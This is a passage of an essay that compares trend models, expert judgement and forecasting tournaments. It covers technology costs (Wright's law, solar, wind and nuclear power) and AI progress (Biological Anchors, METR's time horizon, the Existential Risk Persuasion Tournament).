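All of these studies start from existing forecasts, so they miss technologies that nobody predicted. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, looked for such gaps in the "breakthrough technologies" named by MIT's magazine *Technology Review*. Only four of them had sales of more than $10 billion, compared with eight technologies that the magazine had not named, three of which had sales above $100 billion. Sales are a harsh test for recent inventions, which may need decades to find a market,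 but the magazine would still have missed those eight even if all its choices eventually succeeded.

### Wright's law

The best-tested trend models forecast cost instead of a date of arrival. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright described how the labour and materials needed to build an aeroplane fell as manufacturers built more of them. Under Wright's law, a technology's unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time its cumulative production doubles. As a formula,

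cost = *C* × *x*^(−*b*),

where *C* is the cost of the first unit, *x* is the number of units produced so far, and *b* measures how quickly the cost falls. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). Gambhir, Green and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?*, use the example of a 20% fall per doubling, which they call a learning rate of 20%. In this case *b* is about 0.32. After five doublings, manufacturers have made 32 times as many units and the cost is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of what it was. Cutting the cost to a tenth takes just over ten doublings, or about 1,280 times the original production.

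The law gives a cost for a level of production, so a forecaster who wants a date also has to predict how fast production will grow. Five doublings of cumulative production take ten years if it doubles every two years, but 25 if it doubles every five. Forecasters can skip this step with the general form of Moore's law, in which the cost falls by a constant percentage each year. The two laws give the same forecast when production grows at a steady exponential rate, but diverge if that rate changes. With a 20% learning rate and a doubling every two years, both have the cost falling by about 10.6% a year.

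Researchers test statistical forecasting models by fitting them to only the earlier part of a data series and comparing their forecasts with the later part. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy et al., 2013) tested six proposed laws this way on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) still describes them as the two best statistical methods found so far for forecasting average global costs.

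Tests of this kind can slightly overstate the accuracy of Wright's law. Lafond and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, point out that its forecasts use information about future production, which a real-time forecaster would have to guess. In practice, the errors of the two laws were highly correlated, so when one forecast a technology poorly, the other usually did too.

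Testing also tells the forecaster how large the errors are likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk, which falls by a fixed average amount each year but also receives a random shock. Suppose the shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of *K*, and the forecaster estimates the average fall from *m* years of data. The forecast for *τ* years ahead then has an error with a standard deviation of

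*K* × √(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The first term under the root comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, and it grows faster because that error is repeated every year. With shocks of about 10% a year and ten years of data, the typical forecast is off by a factor of about 1.6 after ten years and 2.2 after twenty. Farmer and Lafond found that real errors were larger than this simple model predicts, because shocks in consecutive years tend to go in the same direction, and they extended the model to include this.

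A forecast with realistic error margins can be quite uninformative. Nagy and colleagues extrapolated from solar costs through 2009. They forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. Coal power cost about 5 cents at the time, so the 2030 range ran from about a twelfth of the price of coal power to about twice that price.

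### Experts against models on energy costs

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) is the closest direct comparison of experts and models. The researchers chose six energy technologies for which they had both actual costs and expert elicitations (structured interviews or questionnaires that collect experts' probability estimates). They used four versions of Wright's and Moore's laws to forecast 2019 costs from various earlier years, then compared both these forecasts and the experts' with actual 2019 costs.

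Each forecast included a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the true cost about nine times in ten. The models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. The middle of the models' forecasts was also closer to the true cost than the middle of the experts' for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by CMCC, one of the institutes involved.

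Both methods were too pessimistic. In five of the six cases, costs in 2019 were lower than the middle forecast. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because policies and markets changed across the whole energy sector in ways that neither the experts' forecasts nor the historical data reflected.

This comparison is better evidence than the mixed collections because experts and models answered the same questions, but it covers only six technologies. If the two methods were equally good, the models would still come closer in at least five of the six cases about 11% of the time. The same subsidies and rush into renewable energy also affected several of the technologies, so they amount to fewer than six independent tests. The longest horizon was ten years, and some experts' ranges included the real cost. The researchers warn against concluding that models are better in most cases.

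The experts' ranges were probably too narrow because of overconfidence, a well-known problem that interviewers try to reduce by asking experts to imagine how the cost might end up outside their range. The interviewers' questions may also have contributed. Gambhir and colleagues describe a review of 13 elicitation studies of low-carbon technologies, in which interviewers always asked how costs would depend on research funding. None of the studies covered how costs would depend on the amount built, which is the only input to Wright's law. If costs fell mainly because factories were producing far more solar panels and turbines, the interviewers had directed the experts' attention to the wrong cause.

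Social pressure may push forecasts the same way. Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk being "laughed out of the room" if they predict that something will become 80% cheaper in ten years, even though solar power had done so. This pressure would make experts' public forecasts more cautious than their private ones, the opposite of what happened with executives' forecasts of self-driving cars. Executives had products to sell, while academics gain little from making a bold forecast in a questionnaire.

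In a 2015 survey, wind power experts predicted much smaller cost reductions than the industry achieved over the next five years. According to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, when researchers repeated the survey, the new panel predicted lower costs, partly because costs had already fallen. Adding a year of data to a trend model makes the same correction automatically.

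### Nuclear power and offshore wind

Nuclear power is the standard example of a technology that did not get cheaper with experience. Forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, according to Farmer and Lafond. They present this as a failure of expert opinion, which is fair, because a curve fitted to American construction costs would have shown that costs were rising. But a forecaster who applied Wright's law with a learning rate borrowed from a technology with falling costs, such as aeroplanes, would have made the same mistake.

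Reactors differ from solar panels in ways that plausibly explain this. A factory makes millions of identical panels and can test a small improvement within weeks. Builders assemble a large reactor on site over many years, often to a design that has changed since the last one. Gambhir and colleagues cite several studies in which smaller, simpler and more standardised technologies had higher learning rates. Similarly, in Meng and colleagues' comparison for 2030, model-based forecasts of cost are lower than the experts' for modular technologies and higher for less modular ones. The industry now hopes to make small reactors in factories, but there is little experience to show how quickly their costs would fall.

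Forecasts of offshore wind, by contrast, were too pessimistic. In 2011 Policy Exchange, a British think tank, criticised the government's plan to go from almost no offshore wind power to nearly 20 gigawatts by 2020. It argued that companies would not have time to learn how to cut costs, and that most of the savings so far had come from research. Costs then fell so quickly that offshore wind went from one of the most expensive low-carbon sources of electricity to one of the cheapest. Gambhir compared forecasts made in 2014 with actual costs and found that costs had fallen much faster than in any of the forecasts.

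A curve fitted to the costs of early offshore wind farms would have been little help in predicting the later fall, because there were few farms and costs had risen during the 2000s as developers moved into deeper water and turbines became more expensive. Gambhir and colleagues attribute the fall to competition, cheaper finance and larger projects, which government subsidies had arguably made possible. Someone who had studied those policies in 2014 might have seen reasons to expect a fall before it appeared in the data. This is the best case for asking experts, although those who made forecasts in 2014 did not predict the fall either.

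Even where costs have fallen for decades, the learning rate depends on which years and countries the forecaster includes. Gambhir and colleagues reproduce an earlier review's ranges of published estimates. The last column of this table applies those ranges to five doublings of production.

| Technology | Range of learning rates | Average | Cost left after five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 10% to 47% | 23% | 59% to 4%, or 27% at the average rate |
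| Onshore wind | −11% to 32% | 12% | 169% to 15%, or 53% at the average rate |
| Offshore wind | 5% to 19% | 12% | 77% to 35%, or 53% at the average rate |

A negative rate means that costs rose with experience, so published estimates for onshore wind range from a two-thirds increase in cost to an 85% fall. Much of this spread comes from studies with short or unusual data series, and a forecaster using a long global series would have less choice. But a forecaster who picks the series after deciding on the answer can make Wright's law support almost any view.

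Trends can also end. Solar panel prices rose slightly in early 2021 because polysilicon, the panels' main raw material, became expensive, and Gambhir told Quartz that prices might eventually reach a floor. Panels are only part of the cost of a solar farm, and the other parts have followed different trends. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* therefore suggests forecasting each part separately and adding the results.

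### Were the questions equally hard?

In a 2019 article for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser reviewed attempts to score long-range forecasts and concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from these attempts. His criticism included the study by Mullins, which he had commissioned.

Many of the original forecasts are too vague to judge. A 1964 forecast said a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew throughout that period, so whether the forecast was right depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. One from 1967 predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources Mullins's team found disagreed, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

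Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is excellently calibrated if they gave each a 50% chance, but very poorly calibrated if they gave each 90%. Kahn and Wiener's result is informative mainly because they gave some indication of their confidence. In most exercises, nobody had planned to check the forecasts, so forecasters had little reason to make them carefully.

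Muehlhauser's most damaging objection is that success rates mean little without a baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a straight line through earlier data, because a forecaster can score well by choosing easy questions. Fye et al. and Mullins did compare forecasts with random guesses, but he did not find those comparisons convincing. Almost any informed person should beat a random guess.

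Trend models could appear more accurate than experts only because they are tested on easier questions. Suppose every method gets 60% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones right. Analysts fit curves mainly where they have long data series, so 80 of their 100 questions are easy, while experts are asked about new inventions and only 20 of their 100 are easy. The analysts will then get 52% right and the experts 28%. In a collection of forecasts like Fye's or Mullins's, that gap would look like strong evidence for quantitative methods.

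It is uncertain how much of the real gap comes from this. Questions with good data are probably easier on average, because a long series usually means that the technology is established and its measure stable. But the fusion triple product also had decades of good data, and its trend stopped almost as soon as it would have been most useful. The objection also does not apply to Meng and colleagues, who compared experts and models on the same technologies and target year and required both to state a range. Their study also avoids vague wording and missing probabilities. It does not show how the methods compare on questions without data, because models cannot be used for those.

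Advocates of trend models have not always tested their own forecasts either. For *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2023), Tsai, Berleant and colleagues searched for studies that extrapolated technology trends and read 327 of them in full. Only 25 met their criteria, which included a clear description of the data and methods and a test of the forecast on held-back data. Some of the rest may have been rejected for other reasons, but readers cannot assume that a published trend forecast has been tested this way. Tsai and colleagues also write that no method is generally accepted as superior, because the choice depends on the field and on whether data or experts are available.

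Philip Tetlock's studies of political forecasts avoid most of Muehlhauser's objections, but when Muehlhauser wrote, most of their results covered horizons of five years or less. Muehlhauser knew of no study without these problems that scored a large and varied collection of forecasts made ten or more years ahead.

A newer approach uses expert judgement where data are missing. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts how complex a technology's parts were and how much each part had to be customised for its site. The researchers then estimated how quickly costs would fall from past technologies with similar ratings. They tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat. The projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%.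 However, the researchers knew the outcomes when they designed the test, and wide ranges are more likely to overlap with actual costs than narrow ones. Still, the experts only had to judge a technology's design, which they could observe, because the estimated rate of cost decline came from earlier technologies.

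## Quantitative models and forecasting tournaments on AI

Forecasters of solar and wind costs can check their curves against new prices every year. Nobody can yet check a predicted date for human-level AI, but researchers can compare the inputs of past models, such as the price of computing, with later measurements. Forecasting tournaments offer another test because their questions cover events only a few years away.

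### Moravec and Kurzweil

The best-known early trend models of AI extrapolated the falling price of computing. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the retina with programs that do similar work, then scaled up the result to estimate that a computer would need about 10¹³ operations a second to match the whole brain. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 computer to reach it by 2030.

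Moravec's two hardware dates were about seven and ten years too late. In 2003 Virginia Tech spent roughly $5 million connecting 1,100 Apple computers into a machine of about the speed he had forecast, and by 2020 a $500 games console could do about 10¹³ simple calculations a second. However, neither machine could do what a brain does.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same trend in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), but he thought the brain did about 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 2,000 times Moravec's figure. He expected a $1,000 computer to match it by 2019. That year, a graphics card at about that price was roughly 200 to 1,500 times too slow, depending on the precision required. Kurzweil also bet in 2002 that a computer would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, and that bet is still open.

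The book also made many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them in random order, accepting anything that had come true by 2011. Of 531 judgements, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false", with the rest unclassified. Armstrong and colleagues consider the combined 42% for "true" and "weakly true" impressive because many of the predictions were specific. In his own reviews, Kurzweil gave himself 102 out of 108 (94%) and 127 out of 147 (86%). Armstrong and colleagues conclude that his model, which extends exponential trends in computing, deserves more attention than his judgement, because someone who counts so many wrong predictions as correct will learn little from them.

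### How Biological Anchors works

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, usually called Biological Anchors, is much more detailed. It uses a four-part calculation to forecast the arrival of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

1. **Compute needed.** Cotra estimated how many operations it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020, using several guesses from biology. One was the computation a brain does while a person grows up. Another was the computation in all animals' brains over the whole of evolution. Others assumed a neural network about as large as the brain, and varied how long a task the AI must attempt before it learns whether it succeeded. She gave each guess a weight.
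2. **Spending.** She estimated how quickly companies would increase the amount they pay for a single training run.
3. **Hardware prices.** She estimated how much more computing each dollar would buy every year.
4. **Algorithms.** Better methods let researchers reach the same result with less computing, so she estimated how quickly the requirement would shrink.

Multiplying the last three gives the growth in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. The forecast date is when effective compute reaches the amount needed. Cotra used a range of possible amounts, so the model gives a probability for each year. According to Epoch AI, the model gives transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052.

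Tom Davidson published a successor in 2023 that accounted for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median about ten years earlier, to 2043.

### The input that was wrong

In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs to Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports the result and applies it to Cotra's model too. Both models assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year.

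The difference is enormous over the distance the models have to cover, which Astral Codex Ten describes as twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10¹². If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the number of years needed is

12 / log₁₀ *g*.

This is about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and about 12 at 10.7-fold, which gives dates of 2042 and 2032 counting from 2020. Cotra's median was later than 2042 partly because she expected growth in spending to slow. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the model's median moved from 2043 to 2030.

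Cotra and Davidson forecast spending and hardware prices closely, and they predicted the enormous growth in data centres. Most of their error came from expecting algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, when measured efficiency tripled every year. A smaller error came from leaving out the lengthening of training runs.

The 30% assumption was largely a judgement. Cotra's main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who retrained six image-recognition programs from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best program of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computing than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. The computing needed for a standard set of optimisation problems had fallen slightly faster, halving every 13 months over 21 years. Cotra chose a slower rate because, she reasoned, researchers can work directly on a narrow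 test with a clear score, but not on a transformative AI that nobody has built. A gain of 30% a year corresponds to a halving every 32 months, twice as long as in her main source. She said there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment and that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

By a rough calculation, the adjustment explains only some of the error. Growth of 3.6-fold a year, with algorithms improving 1.3-fold, implies a forecast that physical computing would grow about 2.8-fold a year.

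| Assumptions | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to cover twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| As in the models: algorithms 1.3-fold, computing 2.8-fold | 3.6 | 22 |
| Algorithms 1.7-fold, the rate in the 2012–2019 data | 4.7 | 18 |
| Algorithms 3-fold, as measured | 8.3 | 13 |
| Algorithms 3-fold and computing 3.6-fold, both as measured | 10.7 | 12 |

Leaving the image-recognition trend unadjusted would have removed about four of the ten lost years. Another five were lost because that trend poorly reflected progress in the leading AI models. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching AlexNet was an easy one. Choosing this trend to represent algorithmic progress was also a judgement, and it mattered slightly more than the adjustment.

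The pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist had noticed this weak input at the time, although his main objection was that the model depended on Moore's law continuing. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, argued that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also pointed out that she had used single values instead of ranges for important rates, which made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

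The strange biological guesses, which attracted much of the criticism, mattered less. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network working on tasks of hours to days, barely changes the date. But Crox's check covers only the rates of growth. If transformative AI needs far more computing than Cotra supposed, or something that computing cannot provide, a date of 2030 will be wrong even though the corrected inputs are right.

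### Models and judgement in 2022

When Epoch AI reviewed forecasts in 2022, it separated those that came from an explicit model from those that people reached by judgement.

| Forecast | Type | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | Judgement | 2039 |
| Cotra's personal forecast | Judgement | 2040 |
| Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records | Judgement | 2043 |
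| Biological Anchors | Model | 2052 |
| Expert Survey on Progress in AI | Judgement | 2059 |
| Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy | Judgement | 2060 |
| Simulating a scanned human brain | Model | 2064 |
| Davidson's base-rate model | Model | After 2100 |
| Spacing of past economic revolutions | Model | After 2100 |
| Rate of major AI discoveries since 1945 | Model | After 3000 |

Epoch AI's staff weighted the forecasts by how much they trusted each one. The weighted median was 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgements. The last model in the table resembles Hanson's method in mathematical form. It starts from a guess at the share of necessary discoveries that researchers have already made, then assumes the rest will come at a steady pace.

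Nobody can say yet which group was closer, because none of the median dates has arrived and the definitions differ. Samotsvety, for example, was forecasting an AI that could pass a Turing test against a very able person with expert help. If such systems arrive in the early 2030s, the judgements will have been more accurate than the models. But the judgements were not independent of the models. Cotra reached 2040 by revising the inputs to her own model, and Epoch AI suspects that the others were also relying on recent progress and trends in computing. If so, their accuracy would partly support trend models that included the right trends.

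Newer forecasts will be easier to score. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", an AI that would make a company's human researchers unnecessary, would arrive before 2029. Lifland and colleagues report that by November Kokotajlo and his co-authors all expected it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. They changed their minds after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if such acceleration compounds. Both forecasts depend on a measured speed-up and on the untested assumption that each improvement in AI will keep producing the next.

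### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. The time horizon measures what AI systems can do, so it avoids the question of how much computing power intelligence needs.

To measure it, METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results of the form

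chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the human time for the task and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. It does not mean that the AI works for that long, because agents usually finish much faster than people. It also does not mean that every task of that length is a coin toss. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

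In March 2025 METR found that the time horizon of AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also noticed a possible speed-up in 2024, to a doubling every four months according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Forecasters therefore had to choose between the long-term trend and a recent one based on only a few models.

METR (2026) faced a similar choice in January, after enlarging its collection from 170 to 228 tasks. The doubling time was 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had estimated 135 days for the first part of 2025.

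### Extrapolations compared with late 2026

METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a 40-hour working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The table extends each earlier rate to 20 November, starting from the release of the best model METR had measured when the estimate was made.

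| Rate used | Starting point | Horizon implied for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025: doubling every 7 months | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 56 minutes | 7 hours |
| March 2025: doubling every 4 months | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 56 minutes | 34 hours |
| August 2025: doubling every 135 days | GPT-5, 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 hours |
| January 2026: doubling every 196 days | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 hours 20 minutes | 19 hours |
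| January 2026: doubling every 131 days | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 hours 20 minutes | 36 hours |
| January 2026: doubling every 89 days | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 hours 20 minutes | 90 hours |

If the working week refers to METR's usual 50% reliability, the four-month rate from March 2025 was very accurate over 20 months. Extrapolating the long series, which many forecasters would have considered safer, gave a value too low by a factor of almost six. But the newest data were not always best. In January 2026 the shortest series gave more than double the measured value, and the one starting in 2023 came closest. At least one extrapolation in the table worked each time, but forecasters had to choose it in advance.

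People who started from the trend and then adjusted it had mixed results. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonable arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, because companies were greatly expanding one kind of training. GPT-5's horizon was little more than a quarter of that. In January 2026 Cotra, who had moved to METR by then, calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and gave an 80% chance that the horizon would be below 40 hours.

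In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but the evidence was weak, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, abandoned her earlier forecast and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. November's figure is well above her first median and well below her second guess. She overcorrected in response to one strong result, although a new model could still change that verdict before the year ends.

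*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put the growth at tenfold a year. That is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate METR reported in November.

### Objections to the time horizon

METR has struggled to find tasks that are hard enough. Its January collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had completed only five of them under timed conditions, and METR estimated how long the others would take. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's ability, though the results looked roughly on trend. The longest horizons, which forecasters most want to extend, are therefore the least certain.

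These errors affect the level of the curve more than its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including those for tasks no person had finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. As with METR's choice of tasks, an error of that size shifts a forecast date by only a few months. The slope could still be wrong if METR had given the harder tasks to more capable people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

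The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the time-horizon scale. He reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the time humans need for them grows. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were almost no harder for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models' horizons moved through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the acceleration that METR noticed in 2024 may have come from the scale. The scale cannot explain all of the acceleration, because the horizon has kept doubling about every four months since then, well above 30 minutes.

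Cotra doubts that the measure makes sense for very long tasks. Teams routinely split up a month's work, though people can't usefully divide the debugging of one small fault. If most year-long projects are collections of shorter tasks, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. A forecaster who waits for a one-year horizon would then expect the important change too late. Cotra thinks dividing projects this way probably won't fully work, because someone has to understand the whole project to divide it well.

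The most serious objection is that the tasks are much tidier than real work. In METR's own experiments, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their scores dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels. The November update added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

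Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark results with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own research work. He estimates that the best model in September had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours on METR-style tasks. This is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. When he compares the same models on benchmarks and internal work, the ratio falls to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. He converted his benchmark figures from another index of AI ability rather than using METR measurements, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, AI would reach any given horizon on real work about a year and a half later than on benchmarks. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

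### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters (generalists selected for an accurate record in forecasting tournaments) answered the same questions about AI and other risks. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters. Participants worked in teams and earned rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

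Hadshar and the institute later put the participants' forecasts into a model by Epoch AI that resembles Cotra's but uses the performance of language models to estimate how much computing is needed.

| Input or result | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI's defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) | $60 million (2023) |
| Annual growth in that cost | 6–11% | 6–20% | 34–91% |
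| Median date for transformative AI | 2065 | 2052 | 2036 |

The superforecasters' cost estimate was far too low. Stanford University's AI Index estimates that Google spent about $190 million on computing to train Gemini Ultra in 2023. Some teams had argued that costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years and that the technology industry was cutting back. In 2020, Cotra had extended a trend of rapidly growing investment, which proved much more accurate.

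Tournament participants also forecast how quickly image-recognition algorithms would become more efficient, using the same AlexNet data that had misled Cotra. The trend in that data, a doubling every 16 months, equals growth of about 68% a year. The superforecasters' typical 5th and 95th percentile forecasts were about 23% and 58%, so even the upper end of their range was below the trend. The experts' range barely included it. One team wrote that such rates "usually revert to the mean". Like Cotra, the forecasters had a measured trend and predicted that it would slow.

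Their direct forecasts were even more cautious. With their own inputs, Epoch AI's model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 for the superforecasters and 65% for the experts. When the institute asked them directly, the medians were 3.75% and 16%. The direct question defined transformative AI as world economic growth of more than 15% in a year, and a forecaster could reasonably doubt that capable AI would cause such growth. But the difference is so large that the participants must have either rejected the model's basic reasoning or failed to connect their answers to the separate questions.

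In 2025 the institute published a report on the accuracy of forecasts for questions whose outcomes were known. These are the probabilities participants had given to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, by June 2025 | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, by June 2025 | 7.2% | 25.0% |
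| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts, by June 2025 | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast had a Brier score of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for the experts'. The experts gave about the same probability as Christiano had. The superforecasters' median date for a gold medal was 2035, which was ten years too late, and the experts' was 2030.

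Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both overestimated progress in some climate technologies. The experts' advantage on AI may therefore reflect knowledge of the field, but four related questions are too few to establish how large that advantage is. Someone who expected fast progress in general would also have done well on all four.

### Other tournaments

Professional forecasters had made the same mistake in 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of four AI benchmarks from the forecasting company Hypermind, with prizes for accuracy.

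| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%, and Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters expected it to pass 50% by 2025. It passed 50% in 2022. The forecasters' predictions for the two visual tests were quite good, though slightly too optimistic for the second. They made their large errors on the two tests of language models, the area where companies were increasing the scale of training fastest.

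Open Philanthropy commissioned the 111 questions in the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament in 2019, on topics including benchmarks, computing, research papers and economic measures. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the combined forecast on each question when it closed. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, though chance could explain that. When all the questions were pooled, the errors cancelled out and there was no sign of bias.

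The forecasts were not very accurate. Prieto used a logarithmic score, in which higher is better and spreading the probability evenly over all possible answers scores zero. The tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for similar questions across the whole site. About 30% of the forecasts did worse than an even spread. Forecasts for two years ahead did no worse than those for under a year, and extra forecasters did not improve accuracy.

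Prieto warns against concluding that AI's practical effects lag behind its test scores. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers in six months depends on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT had much effect on the economy. The AI 2025 Forecasting Survey, which the website AI Digest ran at the end of 2024, had nearly the opposite result. Its participants came fairly close on most benchmarks but greatly underestimated the leading AI companies' revenue.

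### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a standing group of experts about AI, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, so that it can score their forecasts as events unfold. Most of the questions have definite outcomes, but the best-known result from the first report, in 2025, came from a question without one. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, then predicted what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match.

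The average prediction was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute at first presented these figures as the chances of each scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think victory is almost certain. The institute accepted this and corrected its report.

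The critic also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress, and that the lack of a slower option might have pushed respondents towards faster forecasts. One of the report's authors replied that panellists could choose "slow" for any progress below that scenario, and that some thought AI had already reached it. The worry about wording is reasonable, because in an earlier survey by the institute, people gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of rare events.

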